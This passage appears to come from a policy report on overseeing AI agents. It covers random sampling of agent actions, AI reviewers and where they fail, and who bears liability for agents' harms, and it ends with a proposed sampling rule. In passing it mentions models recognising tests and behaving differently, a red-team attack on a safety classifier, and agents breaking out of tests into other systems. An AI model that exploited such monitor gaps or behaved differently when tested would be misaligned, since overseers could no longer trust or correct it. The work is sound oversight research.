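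Sampling is weakest against rare disasters. A harm that occurs once in 100,000 actions would happen twice a day at this company. To rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence, staff would have to read about 300,000 actions without finding a case. At 400 a day, that takes 750 days, during which the harm could happen 1,500 times. The company will probably have changed its model by then, and a sample of the old agents' actions is weak evidence about the new ones.

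Insurance Thought Leadership's *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail* warns that an insurer may review 10% of decisions, then 5%, as AI makes more of them. Reviewing a smaller random share hardly affects the estimate of the error rate, but it matters a great deal for catching individual mistakes. Staff who read one action in 500 at random will catch at most about one bad action in 500.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that human readers make mistakes too. If they wrongly flag 1% of good actions, a random sample of 400 will produce on average about four false findings and 0.4 real ones, so the measured error rate will be 11 times too high. A second person should therefore check whatever the first flags, which is only a few actions a day.

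The company should also decide in advance when to stop and draw a conclusion. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, simulated auditors who recalculated an ordinary 95% confidence interval after every task. The interval contained the true rate at every check in only 53.5% of runs. A wider interval that allows for constant checking did so in 99.5% of runs.

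### When every copy makes the same mistake

If the company's agents misread a line of the refund policy and get 2,000 refunds a day wrong, a random sample of 400 actions will include at least one of these on about 98% of days. Staff can then search the log for every refund of that kind and correct thousands of them. They can also change the instructions for all the agents at once, whereas a tax auditor who finds one invented repair bill has mostly learned about one landlord.

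Shared errors are much more dangerous when something rare sets them off. Agents might make no mistakes except on the one day in 1,000 when a bank's computers go down, and then get everything wrong. Their long-run error rate would be one in 1,000, the same as before. But staff who read 400 actions a day for 300 days would have a 74% chance (0.999^300) of seeing no errors. After 120,000 clean readings, staff using the Rule of Three would put the error rate below one in 40,000, which is 40 times too low.

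The rule fails because it assumes independent draws, and all the actions on one day succeed or fail together. The staff have in effect sampled 300 days, so they can conclude only that bad days make up less than about 1% of the total, however many actions they read each day.

Knight Capital had this kind of fault. Sampling its orders in the years before August 2012 would not have revealed the old code that nearly ruined the firm, because the code wasn't running. A firm-wide limit would have prevented most of the loss, and deployers need similar limits on how much their agents can spend, send or delete in an hour. They can also test agents under the rare conditions that trigger such faults, although models sometimes recognise tests and may then behave differently.

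### What an audit changes

Taxpayers in Denmark and Minnesota changed what they reported because a letter led them to expect an audit and they had money to lose. An agent has no money to lose, and it generally doesn't know that somebody audited another agent yesterday. Auditing agents improves them only if the developer uses the findings to retrain the model, or the deployer uses them to change the agents' instructions, permissions or tasks. The deployer, like a taxpayer, has money to lose, so the prospect of an outside audit may make it more careful.

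A tax audit can make other people more honest even if the agency learns nothing from it. But if nobody acts on the report from an audit of agents, the agents will make the same mistakes the next day.

The company then needs a new random sample to check whether the correction worked. Rerunning the cases that revealed the fault isn't enough, for the same reason the IRS could not convincingly test its risk score on the audits used to build it.

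### AI reviewers in place of human samples

Some companies will be tempted to drop the human readers and let AI review everything. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 code changes written by agents, with each model working at three levels of effort. All 90 changes had passed the usual tests, but 55 were wrong by the study's corrected labels. A review cost about half a cent on average with the smallest model and nine cents with the largest. At those prices, checking all 200,000 actions would cost between about $900 and $17,000 a day, while having people check them would take a staff of about 2,000.

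A mediocre reviewer that checks everything will catch far more than a good one that checks very little. Across all nine settings, the models rejected incorrect changes 41% of the time. At that rate, a reviewer of the company's agents would catch 82 of the 200 bad actions each day, while the random sample of 400 catches one every two or three days. AI reviewers also don't get tired, which may be one reason Anthropic's classifier did so much better than its human testers. They sometimes check things that people don't. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), one scientist remarked that a human reviewer would not have opened the raw code in which an AI reviewer had found a possibly fatal problem.

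AI reviewers can also improve quickly. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's classifier with invented cases, and Anthropic strengthened it in response. The share of attacks the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%, across both the cases Anthropic had seen and others Apollo had withheld.

False alarms are a practical obstacle. The models in Shen and colleagues' study rejected about 9% of the correct changes. At that rate, this company would get roughly 17,000 false alarms a day. Even at the 0.4% that Anthropic measured for its classifier, it would get about 800, twice as many as the staff can read. Anthropic handles this by sending most blocked actions back to the agent, which looks for a safer way, and involving a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

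The more basic objection is that a company can't know what its AI reviewer misses unless someone else looks. Every setting that Shen and colleagues tried accepted at least 45% of the wrong changes. That figure may overstate the reviewer's mistakes, because for 32 of the 55 changes, the original request may not have required what the failing test checked. But only human judgement could settle which of these were real mistakes.

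An AI reviewer's error rate also depends on whose work it is reviewing. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) found that AI reviewers wrongly accepted a larger share of failed code changes when the agents that wrote them were more capable. An unchanged reviewer can therefore get worse as the agents improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges favour models similar to themselves, even after accounting for those models' accuracy.

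Measuring the reviewer's errors once and correcting for them doesn't solve this. In a simulation of four agents by Ameur and colleagues, that method's largest average error in estimating an agent's success rate was 24.5 percentage points, and it never ranked all four agents correctly in 250 attempts. When people checked a random sample of each agent's work instead, the largest average error was below 0.3 points.

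Their method still lets AI look at everything. Adapted to bad actions, it works as follows. For each of the *N* actions, let *m* be the AI reviewer's estimate of the chance that the action is bad, and φ the chance that a person will read it. Let *R* be 1 if a person does read it and 0 otherwise, and *Y* be 1 if that person finds it bad and 0 if not. The estimated share of bad actions is the average over all *N* actions of

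*m* + (*R*/φ)(*Y* − *m*)

For an action nobody reads, this is just the AI's estimate. For one that a person reads, the second term corrects the AI's mistake, and the correction counts more the less likely the action was to be read. In the company's example, an irreversible action has a 300 in 4,000 chance of being read, so each correction counts about 13 times. Other actions have a 1 in 1,960 chance. If the AI was certain that one of these was fine and a person finds it bad, the estimate for that day rises by 1,960 bad actions, because that action represents all the similar ones that nobody read. Daily estimates will therefore vary a lot, and the company should average them over weeks.

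A poor AI reviewer makes this estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, as long as every action has a known chance of being read and the human readers judge correctly. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested a related method in a simulation where all the AI reviewers failed together on about 8% of cases, and the method's results remained valid.

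It makes sense, then, to let AI do most of the reading, but people should keep reading a random sample, including actions the AI has passed. AI review may not let them read a much smaller sample. When Li compared successive versions of agents using 80 tasks with known results, adding the AI reviewers' verdicts narrowed the margin of error by only 5%. A company that wants to know whether this month's agents are better than last month's should plan for nearly as much human reading as without AI.

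## Using liability and signatures for AI agents

Even a company that triages and samples its agents' actions well will leave some harmful ones unread. An agent has no assets to pay for the harm, so the loss falls on the developer that built the model, the deployer that put it to work, the user who gave it a task, or whoever the agent harmed.

### Developer, deployer or user

Suppose a guest asks a hotel's booking agent to cancel one night, and the agent cancels a stranger's holiday. If the hotel gave the agent access to every booking when the agent needed only the guest's, the hotel could have prevented the error. If the model ignored a clear instruction to touch only that guest's booking, its developer could have done more, because the developer can test for the fault and correct it for every customer. If the guest typed in the wrong booking number, the guest could have checked it.

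| | What they can prevent | Whether they can pay | Whether they can insure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Faults in the model | The largest can pay most claims | Difficult, because one fault can cause claims everywhere |
| Deployer | Excessive permissions, bad instructions, missing limits | Ranges from banks to corner shops | Easier, for ordinary errors in one business |
| User | Careless requests, handing over passwords | Usually only small sums | Rarely |

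The deployer is the sensible party to hold liable first for most errors, because it decides what the agents may do, holds their logs and profits from their work. Developers should pay for faults that a careful deployer could not have found, and users should lose only what they knowingly put at risk.

Insurance is harder to arrange than it appears from the table. Suppose 10,000 deployers each have a 1% chance a year of losing $100,000. If the losses are unrelated, an insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, almost always between 70 and 130, and a total payout of around $10 million. If the losses all come from one fault in a shared model, the average annual payout is the same, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. In late 2025, some US insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies.

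Contracts can also make someone pay for harm they can't prevent. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI rules, complains that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies that have little ability to test or fix the model.

### Judging conduct without intentions

In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about discounts for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot answered that Moffatt could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. Another page on the site stated that the airline did not give the discount after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

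In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia called this a remarkable submission because it implied that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but it is fairer than the result for Pintarich, the Australian taxpayer who relied on a computer-produced letter and lost in court.

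Nobody had to ask what the chatbot intended, and *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) argues that the law should treat AI this way in general. Many legal rules depend on a person's state of mind. For example, a US politician who sues over a false statement must show that the speaker knew it was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. If programs have no state of mind, a company could escape such a rule by having a program do the job.

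Ayres and Balkin propose two remedies. Courts could presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Or they could ignore intention and ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program took reasonable care, or met a higher standard where the law already sets one. In general, replacing a person with an AI agent should not lower anyone's duty of care. A firm that manages clients' savings would owe them the same loyalty whether an employee or an agent picked the investments.

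Under this approach, people can be liable for what an agent does on their behalf, for training or supervising it carelessly, or for offering others a program they should know may cause harm. When one company builds a model, another adapts it and a third sells access to it, each company's duty depends on its role.

The law often excuses people who meant no harm, because fear of a lawsuit might stop them from speaking or acting freely. Ayres and Balkin argue that a program has no such freedom to protect. Their argument is convincing for the program but less so for its developer, which might respond to the risk of lawsuits by making the model refuse to discuss any politician's record.

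*Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the main US hacking law requires proof of intent. In the article, law professor Gabriel Weil warns that an agent could do things that would be crimes for a human, and that no one could be liable under current law. Ayres and Balkin's presumption would help victims get compensation, but it is a poor basis for sending anyone to prison, because it would punish a person for an intent that no person had.

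In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) take agents' apparent intentions more seriously. They cite experiments in which agents pursued goals persistently and formed strategies, and set out factors for deciding when a court should treat such conduct as intentional. But they too see no need to make an agent a legal person.

### Blaming the nearest human

Liability can also fall on a person who had little control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology.

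After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, newspapers blamed the operators, who had shut off emergency pumps. But the control room had no direct display of the cooling water level in one important tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the car's original automatic braking did not work while Uber's system was driving. Within days the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and prosecutors never charged Uber.

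The driver had looked away from the road, so the blame was partly deserved. Elish argues that it fell on one person when others had at least as much control. Operators don't always get the blame. When a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, its display indicated to technicians that it had not delivered the dose. By the time the public heard about the accidents, months of inquiry had traced the error to the manufacturer's software.

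An employee who answers approval prompts is in much the same position as the safety driver. If an agent deletes a customer database, the log will record who clicked "yes" and when, and the deployer can truthfully say that a person approved the deletion. But Anthropic's experiment suggests that approval prompts rarely stop dangerous commands, so a deployer that relies on them should pay for the damage when they fail.

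### The case for strict liability

Under most of these rules, liability depends on whether someone took reasonable care. The Future of Life Institute objects that victims can't prove carelessness when the evidence is inside a few developers' laboratories. It wants developers of the most powerful systems to be strictly liable if those systems cause a catastrophe, as with other extremely hazardous activities.

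Strict liability also affects how much a company uses its agents. Suppose an agent earns a company 50 cents for each message it sends to outsiders. Even with reasonable care, one message in 10,000 leaks private information and does $8,000 of harm, an average of 80 cents per message. Under a negligence rule, the careful company owes nothing and keeps sending messages. Strict liability would make it pay the 80 cents, so it would either stop or find a safer method.

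Critics worry that useful agents would disappear too. *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), an article in the magazine Reason, made this objection to two Senate bills, predicting that they would set back American AI and the economy. The rule is meant to discourage the messages in the example, so losing them is not in itself an objection. But the worry is justified when most of the benefit goes to people who don't pay for it. A developer that offers free medical advice might have to pay for every serious mistake while earning nothing from the lives it saves.

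Congress faced a similar problem with childhood vaccines in 1986 and moved most claims to a special fund, now financed by a tax on each dose. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) describes another option, which is to give companies immunity in return for outside audits and disclosure. Immunity without a fund would leave the injured person to bear the loss, even if the audits were informative.

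Some companies are also too poor for liability to deter them. Lawmakers usually respond by requiring insurance, as they do for drivers, but that requires insurers willing to sell it. Lawmakers can also let victims sue a richer party, as US securities law lets investors sue the banks that sell a company's shares. If victims could sue an AI developer for its poorest customers' mistakes, the developer would have a reason to check those customers' insurance before letting their agents make large payments.

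Strict liability doesn't establish who caused the harm. If a pharmacy's agent orders the wrong medicine from a supplier's agent, the patient can't tell which company's software failed. Making both companies liable for the full loss, and letting them divide it afterwards, at least leaves that question to the companies, which have the logs.

### What European law covers

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), takes this approach for some harms. It counts software as a product and, after a correction in May 2026, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

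Both a company that develops an agent and one that sells it under its own brand count as manufacturers. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside them, and the underlying model would probably count as a component. A company that substantially modifies a product and then supplies it or puts it into service becomes a manufacturer too. None of them can use a contract to escape liability to the injured person.

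But the directive covers only injury to people, including medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data not used professionally. It may cover a family's photographs destroyed by an agent, but not a company's customer database. It also does not cover savings that an agent sends to the wrong account. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who give an agent their login details will bear such losses themselves.

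The directive partly deals with the difficulty of proof. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company fails to do so. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. The company can rebut these presumptions. But the company only has to disclose evidence it has, which gives it no clear incentive to keep logs, so other laws or contracts have to require them.

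A manufacturer also escapes liability if it proves that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. That could be a large exception for AI models, whose developers often can't explain a failure until after it happens.

A second law, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped with other losses. It would have made carelessness easier to prove under national law, partly by presuming in some cases that a company's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of efforts to simplify EU law. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, while a leading centre-right member argued that the EU's AI Act was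 enough.

Regulators can fine a company under the AI Act, but the fine does not repay a person who has lost their savings. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament, also wants liability to cover AI that is still under development. A manufacturer is currently not liable under the Product Liability Directive if it proves that it had neither marketed the product nor put it into service. This gap matters because agents have already broken out of tests and into other companies' systems.

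### American bills

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best way to guarantee safety is to make creators liable for what they build. Existing law does not clearly make them liable. Defendants in California can no longer avoid liability by blaming an AI system's autonomy. They can still argue that they took ordinary care or could not have foreseen the harm, according to the website Humanoid Liability.

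U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed making developers liable for failing to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would go further, holding developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. This matters because the owner of a hacked computer has no contract with the developer and never chose to take the risk.

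Other bills try to divide liability between developers and deployers. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) describes the AI LEAD Act, under which a deployer could ask a court to dismiss a claim against it if the developer was available and solvent. This ensures that someone can pay, but deployers would have less reason to be careful when the developer can pay. A later Senate bill avoids this problem in cases where both are at fault by making each liable for the full amount, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*.

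By contrast, a "light-touch" federal policy framework would not hold developers responsible when a third party misuses their tools, according to The Fulcrum's summary. That is fair if a criminal deceives a well-designed agent, but many cases of misuse are foreseeable, and the developer may be the only one who can prevent them.

### Lawyers who sign invented citations

A lawyer who signs a filing in a US federal court certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a proper basis. In 2023 a New York judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. The signature rule worked as intended, because it let the judge hold the lawyers responsible without deciding whether ChatGPT was to blame.

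The problem has grown since. The researcher Damien Charlotin collects court decisions about such material from around the world. He had found more than 500 by November 2025 and more than 1,000 by the following spring. In March 2026, in *Whiting v. City of Athens*, a federal appeals court fined two lawyers $15,000 each over briefs with more than two dozen fake or misrepresented citations. Large firms make the mistake too. *AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers*, an opinion piece on the European Commission discussion site Futurium, cites a brief with invented cases filed by lawyers at the prominent firm Sullivan & Cromwell.

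One firm's failure doesn't support the piece's conclusion that if such careful lawyers can't catch AI errors, no human review can, because nobody has counted the invented cases its lawyers caught before filing. Checking whether a cited case exists takes about a minute, and the signer could lose their licence, so this review is much easier than judging an agent's command in the middle of a task.

The rising count doesn't prove that sanctions have failed either, because more people now use AI to write filings, and judges and opponents look harder for invented cases. Many of the filings also come from people without a lawyer, who have no licence to lose. But there is no good evidence that sanctions have reduced the problem. Courts could find out by checking every citation in a random sample of filings each year. Software could also look up each citation when a lawyer submits a brief, which would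 catch invented cases before a judge reads them.

### Who may sign for Linux

The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers, depends on code from thousands of contributors. Each adds a "Signed-off-by" line to certify that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. The project lets people use AI tools but forbids agents from adding this line. A human must review the AI-generated code, sign off on it and take full responsibility for it. The project also asks contributors to name the AI tool on a separate line.

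This rule keeps a person in charge who can answer questions, and maintainers can refuse that person's later contributions. But a model can reproduce someone else's code without identifying its source, and a signer who reads every line may not recognise it. The rule also doesn't limit how much code one person may sign for. Maintainers could count the lines each contributor signs for in a week and ask questions when someone signs for more than a person could have read.

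### A sampling rule for agents

A person can read an entire legal brief before signing it, but can't feasibly read 200,000 actions a day. The US military's rule for small payments excuses an officer for errors in vouchers left unread under an approved sampling plan. The following rule is this report's adaptation of it to AI agents, not existing law.

1. **Named officer.** The deployer appoints one person in writing for each group of agents. The officer can stop the agents, may not delegate the role, and earns no bonus for the number of actions.
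2. **Stated class of actions.** The appointment names what the agents may do, such as "refunds to the card the customer paid with". Anything else needs a new appointment.
3. **Value ceiling.** The rule covers only actions below a set value, counting the harm as well as the money involved. Software also limits the daily total and adds up payments to the same person, so that an agent can't split a large refund into small ones.
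4. **Approved sampling plan.** Someone independent of the officer approves a plan that defines the population, the number of actions drawn at random, and the error rate at which the agents must stop. A new model or new instructions require a new approval.
5. **Relief for unread actions.** An officer who followed the plan in good faith suffers no penalty for a bad action outside the sample. The officer still answers for the sampled actions.
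6. **Duty to repair.** When the sample reveals an error, the deployer searches the log for similar ones, corrects them and compensates those affected, whether or not they complain.

The first clause has a long history. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes Shruti Rajagopalan's argument that nonhuman legal persons, from Roman associations to modern corporations, have always acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question and replace. For the fourth clause, Stanford Law School suggests asking who would review the additional decisions if use of the system grew a hundredfold. If nobody would, the approval should lapse long before use grows that much.

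The last clause differs most from the military rule, under which the public bears unrecovered losses. A private company's rule must protect only the officer, because if it also excused the company, customers would bear the loss, as Dutch and Australian families did when their governments made mistakes.

The rule works well for a hypothetical online shop whose agents issue 50,000 refunds a month. Reading one costs $2, 2% are wrong, and an average error costs $12. Reading them all would cost $100,000. Reading a random sample of 500 would cost $1,000, and the 990 or so errors among the other refunds would cost $11,880. Leaving refunds unread is cheaper as long as fewer than one in six (2/12) is wrong, and a sample of 500 can easily show that the real rate is far below this. The shop can then search its log and pay the customers who received too little.

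Relying on liability instead of reading each e-mail fails for a health insurer whose agents e-mail 5,000 medical records a month to outsiders, if each record sent to the wrong person does $50,000 of harm. If reading an e-mail before it is sent costs $2, leaving e-mails unread is worthwhile only when fewer than one in 25,000 goes to the wrong person. By the Rule of Three, the insurer would have to check about 75,000 e-mails and find no errors to show that the rate is that low, and the agents take 15 months to send that many. A duty to repair the harm would also help little, because the insurer can't undo the disclosure of a diagnosis.

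These e-mails therefore belong above the ceiling, where each needs a check before the agent sends it. If one in 1,000 is wrong, the agents do $250,000 of harm a month, and reading every e-mail would cost $10,000. Readers who caught only 13.6% of the errors, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, would prevent $34,000 of harm, which justifies the cost but leaves most of the harm in place. The insurer should also have software block e-mails to any address that isn't already in the patient's file. If the remaining risk is too high, the insurer shouldn't let agents send records at all.
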